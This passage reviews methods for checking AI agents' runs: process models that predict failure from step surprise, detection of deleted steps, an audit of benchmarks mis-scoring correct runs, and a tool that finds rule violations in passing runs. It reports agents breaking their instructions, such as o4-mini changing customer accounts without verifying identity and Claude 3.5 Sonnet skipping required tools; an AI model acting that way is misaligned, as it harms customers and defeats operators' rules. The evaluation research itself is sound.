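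Replay fitness, the share of a run's steps that fit the model, predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), because nearly every run had a fitness close to 1 whether it succeeded or not.

Cho and colleagues then used the model to measure how unusual each step was. If an action has probability p in the current state, its *surprise* is −log₂ p. An action taken half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one taken 1% of the time has 6.6 bits. For each run, they computed the average surprise, the highest surprise, the change between the two halves of the run and two similar measures. They also included information about each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were and how often errors occurred. They trained a classifier on labelled runs to combine these measures into a risk score.

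The table gives its AUROC on new runs for seven datasets, along with the share of traces that the model rejected after Cho and colleagues deleted one step:

| Dataset | AUROC for failure | Traces with a deleted step rejected |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom (customer service) | 0.94 | 61% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 0.90 | 84% |
| AgentNet (desktop software) | 0.89 | 97% |
| τ²-bench airline (customer service) | 0.86 | 77% |
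| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.80 | 97% |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.78 | 80% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.70 | 98% |

On the other two datasets, which cover safety and desktop tasks, the AUROC was 0.89 and 0.77.

These predictions are useful, but the model's structure explains only part of them. On SWE-agent's runs, Cho and colleagues compared features based on the model's states with simpler ones that need no model, such as run length and counts of actions and pairs of actions. With the same kind of classifier, the state features reached 0.81 and the simpler ones 0.79. A score based only on how probable the transitions were reached 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The state features include message lengths and error rates, which a list of required screens would not contain.

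The classifier also needs labelled failures, which a tester with three passing traces doesn't have. And it transfers imperfectly between agents. On the customer-service tasks, the average AUROC was 0.88 when the training and test runs came from the same language model, and 0.79 when they came from different models. For retail tasks, the AUROC with different models was only 0.68.

### Models of successful and failed runs

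Cho and colleagues came closer to learning from passing runs alone. They built one model from SWE-agent's successful runs and another from its failed runs. The success model had 9 states and 16 transitions, and the failure model had 25 states and 60 transitions. The overlap they report works out to 13 shared transitions, so most of the transitions in the failure model do not appear in the success model.

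A checker built from the successes would therefore find unfamiliar steps in many failures. But 1,666 of the 2,000 runs had failed, and a larger sample contains more rare transitions whether its runs succeeded or failed. The 16 states that appeared only in failures also came from rare variants in how the labelling rules parsed the tools' output, so they may reflect the labelling more than bad behaviour.

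On the customer-service tasks, the success and failure models had exactly the same structure, so a checker that only tests which action may follow which can't separate good runs from bad ones. Cho and colleagues did not test a milestone check, which might still separate them, because a run can skip a necessary step even when every pair of consecutive actions has been seen before.

Their analysis of SWE-agent's failures suggests how a check of milestones and the terminal state would perform on coding tasks. They sorted the failed runs into two groups. About 44% were long runs that got stuck editing. The other 56% were short, and 98.7% of these reached the submission step. So at least 55% of all failures reached submission, which is the natural terminal state for the task. If those runs also searched and edited files on the way, they would pass a check that requires searching, editing and submitting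 in that order. To catch them, a tester would have to examine the submitted code.

### Deleted steps

These models reject nearly every shuffled trace, but their ability to detect a deleted step depends heavily on the kind of task. They missed 2% or 3% of deletions in coding runs and 20% to 39% in customer service runs, where a skipped step may be an identity check. They predicted failure best in telecom but detected deleted steps worst there, so good results on one test are little evidence of good results on the other.

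A milestone check could do better or worse on the same altered traces, depending on whether its list included the steps that matter. The case study with the missing extension does not measure this, because Sharma and colleagues did not delete or alter individual steps.

### How often hand-written checkers are wrong

Most benchmarks for agents judge a run by its final state or its answer, using a checker that someone wrote for the task. A learned model may look worse or better than it is if the verdicts that serve as the standard are themselves mistaken. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%:

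| Benchmark | What it checks | Failures audited | Run was correct | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer compared with a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

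In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed five posts that each recommended a single book, but the checker rejected the answer. In OSWorld, the checkers failed to recognise eight valid solutions because they took a form the checkers' writers had not expected. Some tasks were broken, meaning that no agent could complete them. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data, and an AssistantBench search ran into a CAPTCHA.

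The 15.3% is not a false-alarm rate, which is the share of all correct runs that are scored as failures. Calculating that also requires the number of correct runs that passed. Leaving out the broken tasks, 16 of the 150 failures (10.7%) were correct runs. Suppose a benchmark scores 500 of 1,000 runs as failures, and all its passes are correct. At that rate, about 53 of the failures would be correct runs, so the false-alarm rate would be 53 out of 553, or about 10%. If the benchmark scored 900 runs as failures instead, it would reject about 96 correct runs and accept 100, and the false-alarm rate would be 49%.

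Dong and colleagues did not audit any runs that the benchmarks had passed, so they have no estimate of false passes.

The estimate also depends on the reviewers and on the evidence in the trace. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged all 150 runs, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including every run on which the language models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for Claude Sonnet to 20.2% for one of the human groups. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the traces, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

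These errors also affect learned models if a benchmark's checker supplies the labels. If the checker rejects correct but unusual solutions, only the more ordinary ones remain among the passing traces. The model may then learn to require states that the unusual solutions skipped, and so repeat the checker's false alarms.

The audit also gives some idea of which failures a check would need to catch in practice. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. A milestone check should catch most of these runs, because a stuck agent rarely reaches the later screens. In another 18 failures, the agent violated the task's specification. A milestone check is less likely to catch these, because an agent that books the wrong date may pass through exactly the same sequence of screens as one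 that books the right date.

### Rule violations in successful runs

Final-state checkers can also accept runs that broke a rule along the way. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, looked for such runs with AgentPex, a tool that takes its rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions rather than learning from passing runs. A language model extracts the rules and, in further calls, compares each trace with them and scores it from 0 to 100. Checking a run took 139 seconds and cost about two cents on average.

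They applied it to 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) violated at least one procedural rule.

Many of the violations behind that figure were minor. The most common was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbid but which need not change the result. This occurred in 128 of the 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 11 cases, the agent did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. Other violations were more serious. Another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying who they were.

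A list of milestones could catch the missing identity check if each passing trace contained a separate state for it, but it could not catch the agent talking and calling a tool at once, because the two actions are forbidden only in combination.

One successful run is less clear-cut. A customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right ones, so the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex lowered its score to 85, partly because the agent did not look up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. That requirement came from a plan a language model predicted for the task. Checking again is sensible if a cancellation can fail silently, but a run that skips this step may still be correct.

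Sharma, Barke and Zorn had people check 15 of the tool's judgments on one set of rules. All 13 reported violations were real, but with so small a sample, up to 25% of the tool's reports could still be false (95% interval). The other two judgments were of runs the tool had found compliant, which is too few to show how often it misses violations. The score for these rules predicted failure on the benchmark with an AUROC of 0.68. A weak relationship is expected because the score measures whether the agent followed its instructions, while the benchmark measures whether it got the right result.

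The choice of label therefore matters for a tester who learns from passing runs. If the tester picked three training runs at random from the 58 with perfect scores, all three would be free of violations only 0.4% of the time. Many of the violations would not change a list of states, but if even one of the three runs had skipped a required lookup or identity check, that step would be missing from the milestones.
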